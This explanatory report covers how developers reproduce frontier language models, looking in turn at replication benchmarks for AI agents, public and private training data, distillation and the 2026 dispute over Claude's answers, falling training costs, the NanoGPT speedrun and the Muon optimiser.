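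A Chinese data centre's records suggest that teams improve with practice. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) compares two early runs there. The first, for a model with 104 billion parameters, used software still in development. The second, for a slightly larger model, was more stable and lost less progress to restarts. Better software was probably part of the reason, but those improvements also came from experience.

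For an inexperienced team, finding the missing details by trial and error at full scale quickly becomes too expensive. Checking 20 details one at a time would take at least 20 extra runs, or $34 million at OPT-175B's estimated cost of $1.7 million each. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* notes that experiments can take ten times as much computing as the final model. Developers therefore test details on small models, where some problems don't appear, or copy published settings without checking them. EleutherAI used GPT-3's settings as a guide because it couldn't afford to compare alternatives for a 20-billion-parameter model.

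### Do released code and AI agents help?

Released code supplies many of the details that a paper leaves out, as it did for Huang and colleagues. The DAPO team published its four changes along with its code and the problems it trained on, so the next team doesn't have to rediscover those changes. Code is less useful for deciding what to do when a training run goes wrong. Meta AI hoped its logbook would help newcomers with that.

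AI agents, which can write code, run it and fix errors by themselves, might now do much of the remaining work, but early results were poor. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. It divided the work into 8,316 separately graded parts, with help from the papers' authors. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. People with PhDs in machine learning did better on some of the same papers.

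Another benchmark, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), tested efficiency techniques directly. Its tasks came from the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Agents started from one record-holding program and tried to reproduce the improvement that led to the next record. Agents using R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini couldn't match the human speed-ups even with a detailed description of the exact code changes, so missing information can't explain their failure.

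Agents did better in studies from 2026, although the tasks were different. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gave agents the original code and data. The agents seldom seemed to rely on memory, since Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could fully identify only 11.1% of the papers from anonymised files. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes twelve replication runs on four papers about modelling physical systems. The agents kept a record of their work and had to pass regular checks, because instructions alone hadn't been reliable enough.

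*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (August 2026) reports tests of how well AI agents replicate papers, using Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 with one GPU and 60 minutes for each task. All three left plenty of room for improvement. They did worst on papers about language, including large language models, and had more trouble with recent papers than with older ones. The researchers suggest that the agents had seen less about the recent papers during training. Those papers also tend to use more compute, so an agent with one GPU has to work out a smaller version of the experiment.

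Agents were weakest at reproducing recent work on language models, which is mostly what a developer trying to catch up with a frontier lab would want to copy. Stronger models released since those tests, including Claude Fable 5.2, would probably do better. But none of these benchmarks includes a training run that lasts for weeks on hundreds of chips, so it is unclear how much of the work of Meta's on-call engineers an agent could do.

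## Is training data what holds replication back?

A developer with a lab's method, the unwritten know-how and enough chips still needs training data. For models like GPT-3, data was a minor expense and not much of an obstacle. In the Rethink Priorities case studies, Cottier estimated that producing GPT-3's raw dataset cost about $660,000, with a 90% range of $270,000 to $1.3 million. Computing for the average project of this kind cost about 31 times as much (range 7 to 97).

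Ordinary web text is still cheap, and public collections are now large enough to train a very big model. But frontier labs also train on material that nobody else can download, such as examples written by paid experts, practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and conversations with their own users. Developers trying to reproduce the labs' work can replace some of this material by training on a stronger model's answers, a practice that has led to a dispute between American and Chinese developers.

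### CLIP: a public model with private data

OpenAI's CLIP is an unusually clean test of how much secret training data matters, because OpenAI published almost everything about it except the data. At each training step, CLIP sees 32,768 image-caption pairs and learns to pick the right caption for each image from the whole set. It can then sort photographs into categories it was never trained to recognise, by choosing the category name that best fits each one.

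Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) released trained CLIP models and described the design in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They didn't release the 400 million image-text pairs they had collected from the internet, and they explained how they chose the pairs in only a few sentences.

#### A substitute in six months

LAION, a volunteer group, released its own set of 400 million image-caption pairs in August 2021, six months after the CLIP paper (Schuhmann, 2021, *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset*). The pairs came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For captions, LAION used the short text descriptions that many web images carry for people who can't see them.

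Most such captions are poor. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) first removed very short captions, very small images and duplicates. They then used OpenAI's own CLIP model to score how well each remaining caption matched its image, and kept pairs that scored at least 0.3 out of 1, a cut-off they chose by looking at examples. LAION published links instead of the images, along with a program that could download 100 million images in 20 hours on one ordinary machine.

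A much larger version followed in 2022, with 5.85 billion pairs, 2.3 billion of them in English. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) report in *LAION-5B* that filtering removed about 90% of 50 billion candidate images. They also trained copies of CLIP. With 400 million pairs, their largest copy scored 72.8% on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, where OpenAI's model scored 75.6%. A copy trained on the 2.3 billion English pairs scored 75.2%. LAION could therefore nearly make up for less well-chosen data by using almost six times as much.

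LAION's method could find image-text pairs that CLIP scored highly, but it couldn't show how OpenAI had found good pairs before CLIP existed. It also depended on OpenAI having released CLIP. For several later image-text systems, including Google's ALIGN and BASIC, developers released neither the model nor the data.

#### Meta's reconstruction

It took Meta until September 2023, 31 months after OpenAI's paper, to work out a selection method that didn't need CLIP. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie et al., 2023) started from the few sentences OpenAI had published about its own method. OpenAI had searched for captions containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and kept up to 20,000 image-caption pairs for each.

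The team rebuilt the list from English Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary database. OpenAI had said that it included single words that appeared at least 100 times in Wikipedia, but it hadn't given its thresholds for two-word phrases or article titles. Xu and colleagues guessed these, choosing values that brought the total to 500,000 entries. They also substituted page views for search figures they couldn't find. Then they searched captions from Common Crawl for the 500,000 entries and found 1.6 billion matching image-caption pairs.

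The matches were extremely uneven. Just 16,000 entries, about 3% of the list, accounted for 94.5% of all matches, and "photo" alone appeared 54 million times. The limit of 20,000 corrects this. For each entry in a caption, the program keeps the pair with probability

20,000 / number of matches for that entry

or always, if the entry has fewer than 20,000 matches. One success is enough to keep the pair. A caption that matches only "photo" and "black" (33 million matches) therefore has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of staying in. If the caption also names a rare bird, the pair always stays.

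Xu and colleagues then trained models with OpenAI's design and settings, changing only the data. These are the ImageNet scores with 400 million pairs:

| Model | OpenAI's data | LAION's data | Meta's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (cheapest to train) | 63.4% | 62.9% | 65.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.3% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| ViT-L/14 (largest) | 75.5% | 72.7% | 76.2% |

Models trained on LAION's data scored lower than those trained on OpenAI's, by only half a point for the model that needed the least compute but by almost three points for the largest. A developer who had tested only the first model would have thought LAION's data was nearly as good as OpenAI's.

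The limit on common entries raised accuracy more than matching captions against the list did. The model that needed the least compute scored 57.4% on ImageNet when trained on unfiltered English captions, 60.8% when the captions were matched against the list, and 65.5% when the limit was added. Training on all 1.6 billion matching pairs without the limit gave only 61.9%, despite using four times as much data. The exact limit mattered less, since 15,000 and 35,000 gave almost the same score.

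OpenAI had published the 20,000 figure in 2021, so outsiders can't have spent most of the 31 months trying to discover it. The tests didn't require much compute either, since the least demanding model took four days on 64 GPUs. LAION's substitute was good enough for many purposes, including training the image generator Stable Diffusion, which probably reduced the pressure to find OpenAI's method. Outsiders also couldn't tell from the paper that the sentence giving the 20,000 figure was so important.

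Meta's result doesn't prove that Meta recovered OpenAI's exact recipe. OpenAI's sources are still unknown, and Meta used web pages collected as late as January 2023, two years after OpenAI announced CLIP. Small choices in collecting the pages also made a difference. When Xu and colleagues applied their method to another public pool of image links, the models scored about two points lower than with the same number of image-text pairs from Meta's own pool. They suspected that the pool's creators had kept only links starting with "http", which excludes the relative links (those that omit the site's address) that many good websites use internally.

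### Public text collections

Text has been easier to replace than CLIP's images, at least in quantity. The Brown students' OpenWebText had about 9 billion tokens in 2019, and later collections grew quickly:

| Collection | Developer | Released | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Brown University students | August 2019 | 9 billion tokens |
| The Pile | EleutherAI | December 2020 | 300 billion tokens |
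| RedPajama | Together AI and partners | April 2023 | 1.2 trillion tokens |
| FineWeb | Hugging Face | April 2024 | 15 trillion tokens |

OpenWebText copied GPT-2's training data, and Schuhmann and colleagues describe the Pile as a loose imitation of GPT-3's data. RedPajama followed Meta's description of the training data for its first LLaMA model and came out less than two months after the model. FineWeb has almost as many tokens as the 15.6 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, so a shortage of web text wouldn't stop anyone from training a model of that size.

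The harder part is deciding which pages to keep. Hugging Face trained more than 70 small models to compare filtering rules for its FineWeb dataset, using about 80,000 H100 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $160,000, which is affordable for a small company but not for a student. Hugging Face published the results, so neither has to repeat the work.

Hugging Face also released FineWeb-Edu, a smaller collection filtered with the help of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which graded about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Hugging Face then trained a small, fast program to imitate those grades and used it to score all of FineWeb. Keeping only pages with a grade of 3 or more left 1.3 trillion tokens. A small test model trained on this filtered text scored 37% on a broad knowledge exam, compared with 33% for one trained on the same amount of ordinary FineWeb text. As with LAION's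 images, the filtering depended on a good model that another company had released.

#### How much compute does better data save?

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimated the saving using copies of GPT-2 that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, had trained. By Karpathy's account, the original GPT-2 trained on about 100 billion tokens, counting repeats. Training on FineWeb-Edu, Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, with fewer than 30 billion tokens, a saving of three to four times. He matched the smallest GPT-2 with 10 billion tokens, a saving of about ten times.

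Better text explains only part of Karpathy's efficiency gain over OpenAI. OpenAI trained on a small dataset repeatedly, perhaps ten times, and a model learns less from a page on each repeat. Karpathy used fresh text throughout and a better balance between model size and amount of training text. Gundlach thinks OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently just by collecting more text of the same quality. He estimates the gain from better text alone at two to four times, well below the 12x that Patel and Han measured for small models. The gain in general ability could be even smaller, because FineWeb-Edu may resemble HellaSwag's questions by chance.

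Larger experiments have had similar results. DataComp-LM, a public project from 2024, produced a 7-billion-parameter model that nearly matched Meta's Llama 3 8B on a range of language tests and took 6.6 times less compute to train. The comparison makes the public data look better than it is, because Meta trained its model on far more text than was efficient to get a small model that takes less compute to run. Still, open developers now have good enough web text that poor filtering no longer explains much of their lag.

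Most companies that release open-weight models don't share their training data, though, so even if it is better than the public collections, other developers can't use it.

### Data that followers can't download

The web is becoming less open to new collectors. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined about 14,000 websites that supply the main public text collections, checking each site's robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automatic collectors may visit. Within a year, websites had closed off at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used Google collection. The share was 28% for the most important and actively maintained sources. Earlier copies still exist, so the restrictions mainly make recent text harder to get.

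A rich company can pay for access instead. The Brown students had followed Reddit's links for free, but by early 2024 Google was paying Reddit a reported $60 million a year for its content. That annual fee is about 90 times Cottier's cost estimate for GPT-3's entire raw dataset.

Books are a bigger problem for open developers. The Pile originally included nearly 200,000 pirated books, which its hosts took down in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Anthropic, which had also downloaded pirated books, agreed in 2025 to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. At that price, the Pile's books would cost almost $600 million. The judge had also ruled that Anthropic could legally train on printed books it had bought and scanned. A company can keep such scans to itself, but an open project can't publish them for others to train on.

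In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM Should Be Its Training Data* (2025), Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text for 64 language models from scratch. Even at very low wages, it would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens are about 225 billion words. At a rough estimate, paying people $5 an hour to write that text at 1,000 words an hour would cost about $1.1 billion, compared with Cottier's figure of $12 million for the final training run. Nobody pays this, so it isn't a barrier today, but data is cheap largely because developers can use other people's writing without paying for it.

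#### Experts and practice tasks

Labs pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to create some of their training data by writing example answers or comparing a model's attempts. Surge AI, one of the companies that organise this work, reportedly had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024. The nearest public equivalent at the time was OpenAssistant, a dataset of about 161,000 messages that more than 13,000 volunteers working with LAION had written by 2023. Volunteers can write good general conversations, but it is harder to find enough who can check a tax return or a legal contract.

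Reinforcement learning needs practice environments, which are programs where a model can attempt a task and get an automatic score. One example is a copy of a software project with a bug to fix and tests that check the fix. Mathematics problems with known answers are easy to share, and the DAPO team did so. A realistic copy of an office's software, with thousands of tasks and reliable scoring, takes much more work to build.

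In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. That would be about a quarter of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on computing for training and research in 2025. In Cottier's figures for GPT-3-like models, the raw data cost about 3% as much as the computing. The comparison is loose, because the $1 billion had only been discussed and would have been spent partly in 2026. Even so, data seems to have become a serious expense for the leading labs at the stage of training where they have made much of their recent progress.

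Open-source developers can use public training environments, including those on a sharing hub that the start-up Prime Intellect opened in August 2025. Environments are software, so they are easier to copy than an experienced engineer's judgement, but labs have little reason to release their own.

#### Users' conversations

Companies with popular products also learn from users' conversations, which show which tasks matter to users and where the model fails, and sometimes include users' corrections. WildChat, a public collection from 2024, contains a million ChatGPT conversations with about 2.5 million user messages. By mid-2025 ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion messages a day, a thousand times as many as in the whole collection.

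It is harder to judge how useful all these conversations are than to count them. Having so many may help less than it seems, because most requests are routine, privacy rules limit how the conversations can be used, and a developer can learn a lot from a small sample. But a developer trying to catch up can't buy or recreate them, and can collect its own only by attracting users.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

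Distillation lets a follower avoid much of this expense. In its original form, a small "student" model learns from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible next word. Training makes this number as small as possible:

loss = −Σ p(w) × log q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible words. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". An ordinary training example shows only that the next word is "Canberra". A teacher might give "Canberra" 95%, "Sydney" 4% and "banana" almost nothing, so the student also learns that "Sydney" is a more plausible wrong answer than "banana".

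Customers of a closed model usually see only the text it writes, not the full probabilities. They can still use that text as training examples, as if a human expert had written it. Epoch AI notes that this isn't distillation in the strict sense, but most people now use the word for this too.

#### What DeepSeek's experiment showed

DeepSeek tested the looser method when it released R1 in January 2025. It used 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1, to train several smaller open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. Epoch AI compares the results on the AIME mathematics competition, an easier set of mathematics problems called MATH, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science:

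| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distilling R1 into a smaller model preserves most of its performance on easier mathematics problems. The 7-billion-parameter model scores less than five points below R1 on MATH but more than 22 points below it on GPQA, which requires more knowledge. A developer who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability the smaller model had acquired.

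Distillation also worked much better than copying R1's training method. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME after training on R1's answers, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning. Developers who distill a model don't have to know how it learned to reason, so details missing from a paper matter much less.

Distillation took little compute. At about 5,000 tokens each, the 800,000 examples come to 4 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, one pass through them with the 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a five-thousandth of R1's estimated 4 × 10²⁴. Distillation needed so little because Alibaba had already trained the base model and released it. That training used 18 trillion tokens and took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as R1.

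#### Several-fold, but probably not ten-fold

Some followers have about a tenth of a leading lab's compute, so Epoch AI asked whether distillation could make up the difference. On MATH alone, the R1 experiment suggests savings of more than a hundredfold in pretraining compute. On GPQA they are only several-fold. The saving for general ability is what matters for catching up, and the evidence on that is thin:

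- Olmo 3, an open-source model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests while training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used other improvements as well, so sixfold is an upper limit for what distillation contributed.
- OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do much worse on some tests.

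One of these figures measures tokens and the other measures parameters, and neither translates directly into compute. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce compute severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold.

Distillation also has limits that more data can't remove. A student model much smaller than its teacher can't retain all of the teacher's knowledge, and Epoch AI would be surprised if one a hundred times smaller kept the same broad abilities. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their developers had in mind but worse on other tasks. A model usually needs practice and feedback on its own attempts to reason well across many kinds of tasks, so a developer trying to catch up still has to build environments and run reinforcement learning.

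A follower also can't start collecting a model's answers until it has access to that model, and it then needs time to train its own. If a lab keeps its best model to itself or to a few chosen customers, others have to wait. Distillation can shorten the lag behind a model on public sale, but it seldom gives the follower's model abilities that the original lacks.

### The dispute over Claude's answers

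On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says they generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude. It calls distillation itself, training one model on another's answers, a "widely used and legitimate training method". Labs routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long-running debate over the line between fraud and standard practice.

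The accusations then widened. In June Anthropic attributed 28 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In July the US government accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its main model. In September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, and Anthropic published new figures, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* reports. They cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives a daily average:

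| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | 20,000 |

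Anthropic's September report also accused DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot and others of misusing their own users' data. According to the headline of Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), Anthropic says Chinese users' data leaked to its models during distillation. If Anthropic is right, these companies were combining two scarce kinds of data, real users' requests and a stronger model's answers.

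China's commerce ministry rejected the American claims as "groundless and legally unsound". China maintains that its AI industry made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Alibaba didn't answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

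The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a company can make real advances of its own and also train on Claude's answers. DeepSeek's compressed key-value cache, for example, is a change to the model's design that Claude's text could not have supplied. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check how it attributed the exchanges to each one. The counts also don't show how many exchanges were used for training, since developers sometimes query rival models to test them or to get help with code.

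The alleged volumes are large enough to matter, though. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each. That is 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

Other evidence about who copied whom is weaker. Comparisons of the words that different models overuse suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's output to Google's. Epoch AI isn't sure how much to trust this method, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

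In October Anthropic said that new safeguards had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to collect. That would reduce the 100 billion tokens to between 1 and 10 billion, about the amount DeepSeek needed to train the models it distilled from R1. That might be enough for one narrow skill, but a follower would probably want more for a model with broad abilities. Anthropic also said that its measures had cut the amount of written-out reasoning that others could extract by a factor of 10 to 100. This may hurt followers more than losing ordinary answers, because R1's examples were so useful due to the reasoning they contained.

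## What can one person train, and what stays out of reach?

A developer who has the method and the data still has to pay for the computation. Matching old models has become so cheap that one person can train a better model than GPT-2 in an afternoon, for about the price of a tank of petrol. For a model near today's frontier, the final training run alone costs millions of dollars, and the experiments behind it cost more.

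### The falling price of GPT-2

OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for a week. At $8 per device-hour, that comes to about $43,000. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy matched it in 24 hours on one server with eight H100 chips, according to 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. In January 2026 he used nanochat, his short public program for building a small chatbot, to train a model that beat GPT-2 in three hours. His *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* puts the cost at $73, a roughly 600-fold drop in seven years. A later version takes about two hours and costs $48, or $15 on spare cloud machines, according to AI Paper Delta's *NanoChat*.

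The 2024 run matched GPT-2 on one test, HellaSwag, while nanochat beat GPT-2's average score across 22 tests. Neither run is a strict replication of GPT-2, and all these prices exclude the cost of earlier experiments.

Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and Gundlach have each tried to divide up the fall. Gundlach's reckoning stops at the $672 run:

| Source of the saving | Byrnes, 2019–2026 | Gundlach, 2019–2024 |
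|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 10x |
| Better learning methods | 5x | Not separated |
| Better data | 8x | 3x, including better use of the data |
| Getting more out of the chips | 2.5x | 2.25x |
| Total | 600x | About 70x |

Gundlach's estimate of the hardware saving is close to Byrnes's once it is adjusted for number format. Gundlach compares a TPU v3 device, which performs up to 420 trillion operations a second for $8 an hour, with an H100, which performs up to 1,979 trillion for $3.44. That would make computation 11 times cheaper. But the H100 reaches that speed with 8-bit numbers, and Karpathy's 2024 run used 16-bit numbers, which halve the speed. Adjusting for this lowers the hardware saving to about 5.5x and raises the saving from using the chips more efficiently to about 4x.

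A rough check supports the higher figure for chip use. If OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 100 billion tokens, as Karpathy believes, the 6ND formula implies it used about 11% of its devices' top speed. Karpathy used about 40%. Gundlach warns that the estimated amount of training behind GPT-2 could be off by a factor of three.

Byrnes and Gundlach disagree more about data. Byrnes guesses 8x, based on how much more care went into nanochat's training text than into GPT-2's Reddit links. Gundlach's 3x also includes the benefit of not repeating the same text many times. The later fall in cost from $672 to $73 supports a lower figure for data. Karpathy was already using the same educational web collection in 2024, on the same kind of chip, so most of the eightfold cut in training time since then must have come from better methods and code.

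### The NanoGPT speedrun

Karpathy took most of nanochat's improvements from the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest whose records early AI agents couldn't reproduce. Contestants use eight H100s to train a model with about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The clock stops when the model's average error on unseen web text falls to 3.28. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, so 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 27.

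Contestants can change almost anything except the text, but they must repeat the run enough times to show that the result wasn't luck. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's page, gives the rules and the early records. Karpathy's program took 45 minutes in May 2024, and by January 2025 contestants had cut that to three minutes. Three Yale students reached 81.2 seconds in May 2026. An AI system from the company Recursive later lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*. At $24 an hour for the server, the price of one run fell from $18 to about 52 cents.

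Most of the gain came from ideas that already existed. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, set by 36 people, which together made training 31 times as fast. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries contributed a 6.7x speedup, substantial adaptations of earlier work 3x, and new inventions 1.6x. In the first 20 records, contestants were mostly catching up with published research. Only one of those records was based on a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

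Gundlach used the contest to estimate how fast training methods improve. He found that nearly all the gain came from doing less arithmetic, while faster software contributed only about 1.1x. The contest's starting design dated back to 2019, so the 30-fold gain works out to about 1.6x a year over the seven years to 2026. Counting only the two years of the contest would give more than 5x a year. Gundlach thinks some of the gain comes from tuning to the contest and won't help larger models.

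A 52-cent run also takes a lot of work to develop. In July, METR interviewed two prolific contestants and estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours, worth $2,400. At that rate, the drop from three minutes to 86 seconds cost about $180,000 in labour. The estimate is very uncertain, but it is consistent with the students' experience. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes about two dozen approaches, most of which made the model worse. The one that succeeded changed about 15 lines of code and saved 0.6 seconds.

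Outsiders can learn these tricks immediately, but only if they know where to look. As of autumn 2025, many of the newest ones had appeared only in the contest's code, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

### Muon, from a contest to trillion-parameter models

Muon, an optimiser, was the only invention among the first 20 records. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, introduced it with Jeremy Bernstein in October 2024, and it cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.

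AdamW, the usual optimiser, decides separately how much to change each parameter. Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. The raw update to a matrix usually pushes hard in a few directions and weakly in all the others, so the model learns mostly along those few. Muon makes the pushes nearly equal. It scales the update down, then applies this formula five times to the strength s of the push in each direction:

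s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A strong push of 0.9 becomes 0.68, and a weak one of 0.1 becomes 0.71. The same formula works on the matrix itself using only multiplication and addition, which GPUs do very fast, whereas computing the directions explicitly would be too slow. Muon also needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per parameter instead of two.

Moonshot found that Muon's advantage shrank on larger models. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, traced part of the problem to parameters that kept growing until 16-bit numbers could no longer represent them precisely. They fixed this with weight decay, a standard method that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step.

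They also found that Muon changes large matrices too little. The typical change to one parameter is 1/√m, where m is the matrix's longer side. That is 1/64 for a side of 4,096 and 1/128 for a side of 16,384. Multiplying each update by 0.2 × √m makes the typical change 0.2 for every matrix, about the same as AdamW's. With both corrections, Muon matched AdamW's result with about 52% of the FLOP, a compute multiplier of nearly 2x.

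Moonshot published these results in February 2025, four months after Muon's debut, along with its code and a 16-billion-parameter model. In July it released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a Muon variant called MuonClip. Muon had gone from a contest that anyone with a rented server could enter to one of the largest open-weight models in nine months. Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, according to PyTorch. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), DeepSeek adopted it for V4 and kept Moonshot's scaling rule almost unchanged, with a constant of 0.18 instead of 0.2.

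### Why small gains often shrink

Muon is an exception among the contest's methods. Jordan expects some of the others to fail at larger sizes, especially those that put extra constraints on the network. By October 2024, when the record was 12 to 13 minutes, contestants' methods had made training about 3.5 times as fast. On a model 12 times larger, the same methods matched GPT-2 for $233, while Karpathy's program cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. The two comparisons use different tests, but they suggest that some of the gain was lost at the larger size. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* also expresses no strong conviction that speedrun methods scale.

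The best training settings change with model size. Karpathy found that one setting needed a new value for a larger model, and concluded that "small-scale tuning doesn't transfer". He still runs many of his experiments on a model that trains in five minutes, because most ideas that work on it also work on larger models.

Poor comparisons also make new methods look better than they are. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten optimisers after tuning each one carefully. The advantage of Muon and similar methods over AdamW fell from 1.4x for models with 100 million parameters to 1.1x at 1.2 billion. If that trend continued, Muon would give a frontier lab almost no benefit. But *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that the advantage persists when developers adjust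 the settings properly for each model size.

Whether Muon beats AdamW also depends on whether people compare them on data or training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon always did better with equal data, but AdamW was faster for language models because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time. Jordan had measured less than 2%. The amount of computation in Muon's matrix step doesn't depend on how much text is in a batch, so it matters much less in large training runs. Moonshot's 2x figure comes from its own tests, but three developers chose Muon for very expensive models, which is good evidence that it is worth using at scale.

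A method that would help a lab can also fail in a short contest. The Yale students tried several optimisers that build up long-term averages, but a run of about 1,500 steps was too short for those averages to become useful.

### What a current model costs

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, since updated). The 6ND formula puts its training compute at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is twice as high, presumably because it also counts the training of Kimi K2, the model Moonshot built K2.5 from.

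The 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP given by Epoch AI would cost $7 million to $33 million, on the same assumptions about chips and rent as for GPT-3. A three-hour nanochat run at half the chips' top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so one person would have to pay for roughly 140,000 such runs to match that total.

The experiments cost more than the final training run. At Z.ai and MiniMax, the final run used 12.3% to 22.6% of research and development compute. If Moonshot's share was in the same range, the compute to develop K2.5 cost between $31 million and $270 million.

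Even for a tiny model, finding a better training method can take many experiments. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents searched for a better optimiser in a version of the speedrun that counts training steps. They lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930, after about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200 chips. At $3 an hour, one run would cost about $4 and the whole search $42,000.

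A small organisation can still train a useful model from scratch. *No Second Run* (2026), by a newly formed team at SII and Xinxu AI, describes 801, a model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion per token. The team trained it on 11.8 trillion tokens in three months, using about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, two thirds as much as GPT-3 took. The model outperformed Alibaba's similar-sized Qwen3-30B-A3B from 2025.

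The team could afford only one full run, which took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. It first ran two pilots, stopping the first after 1 trillion tokens and the second after 3 trillion. At the 1-trillion mark, the average score on 22 tests was 47.8 for the first pilot, 52.0 for the second and 56.8 for the final run. The pilots used a third as many tokens as the final run, but without them the team would have used a much worse recipe for its only full run. A developer with a tenth of the budget would have had to rely on smaller experiments, which the team found were not enough to determine how the design, data and software interact at full scale.

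Anthropic's compute spending of nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $4.5 million an hour. The cost of Kimi K2.5's final training run equals between 100 minutes and seven hours of that spending, which includes the cost of serving customers.

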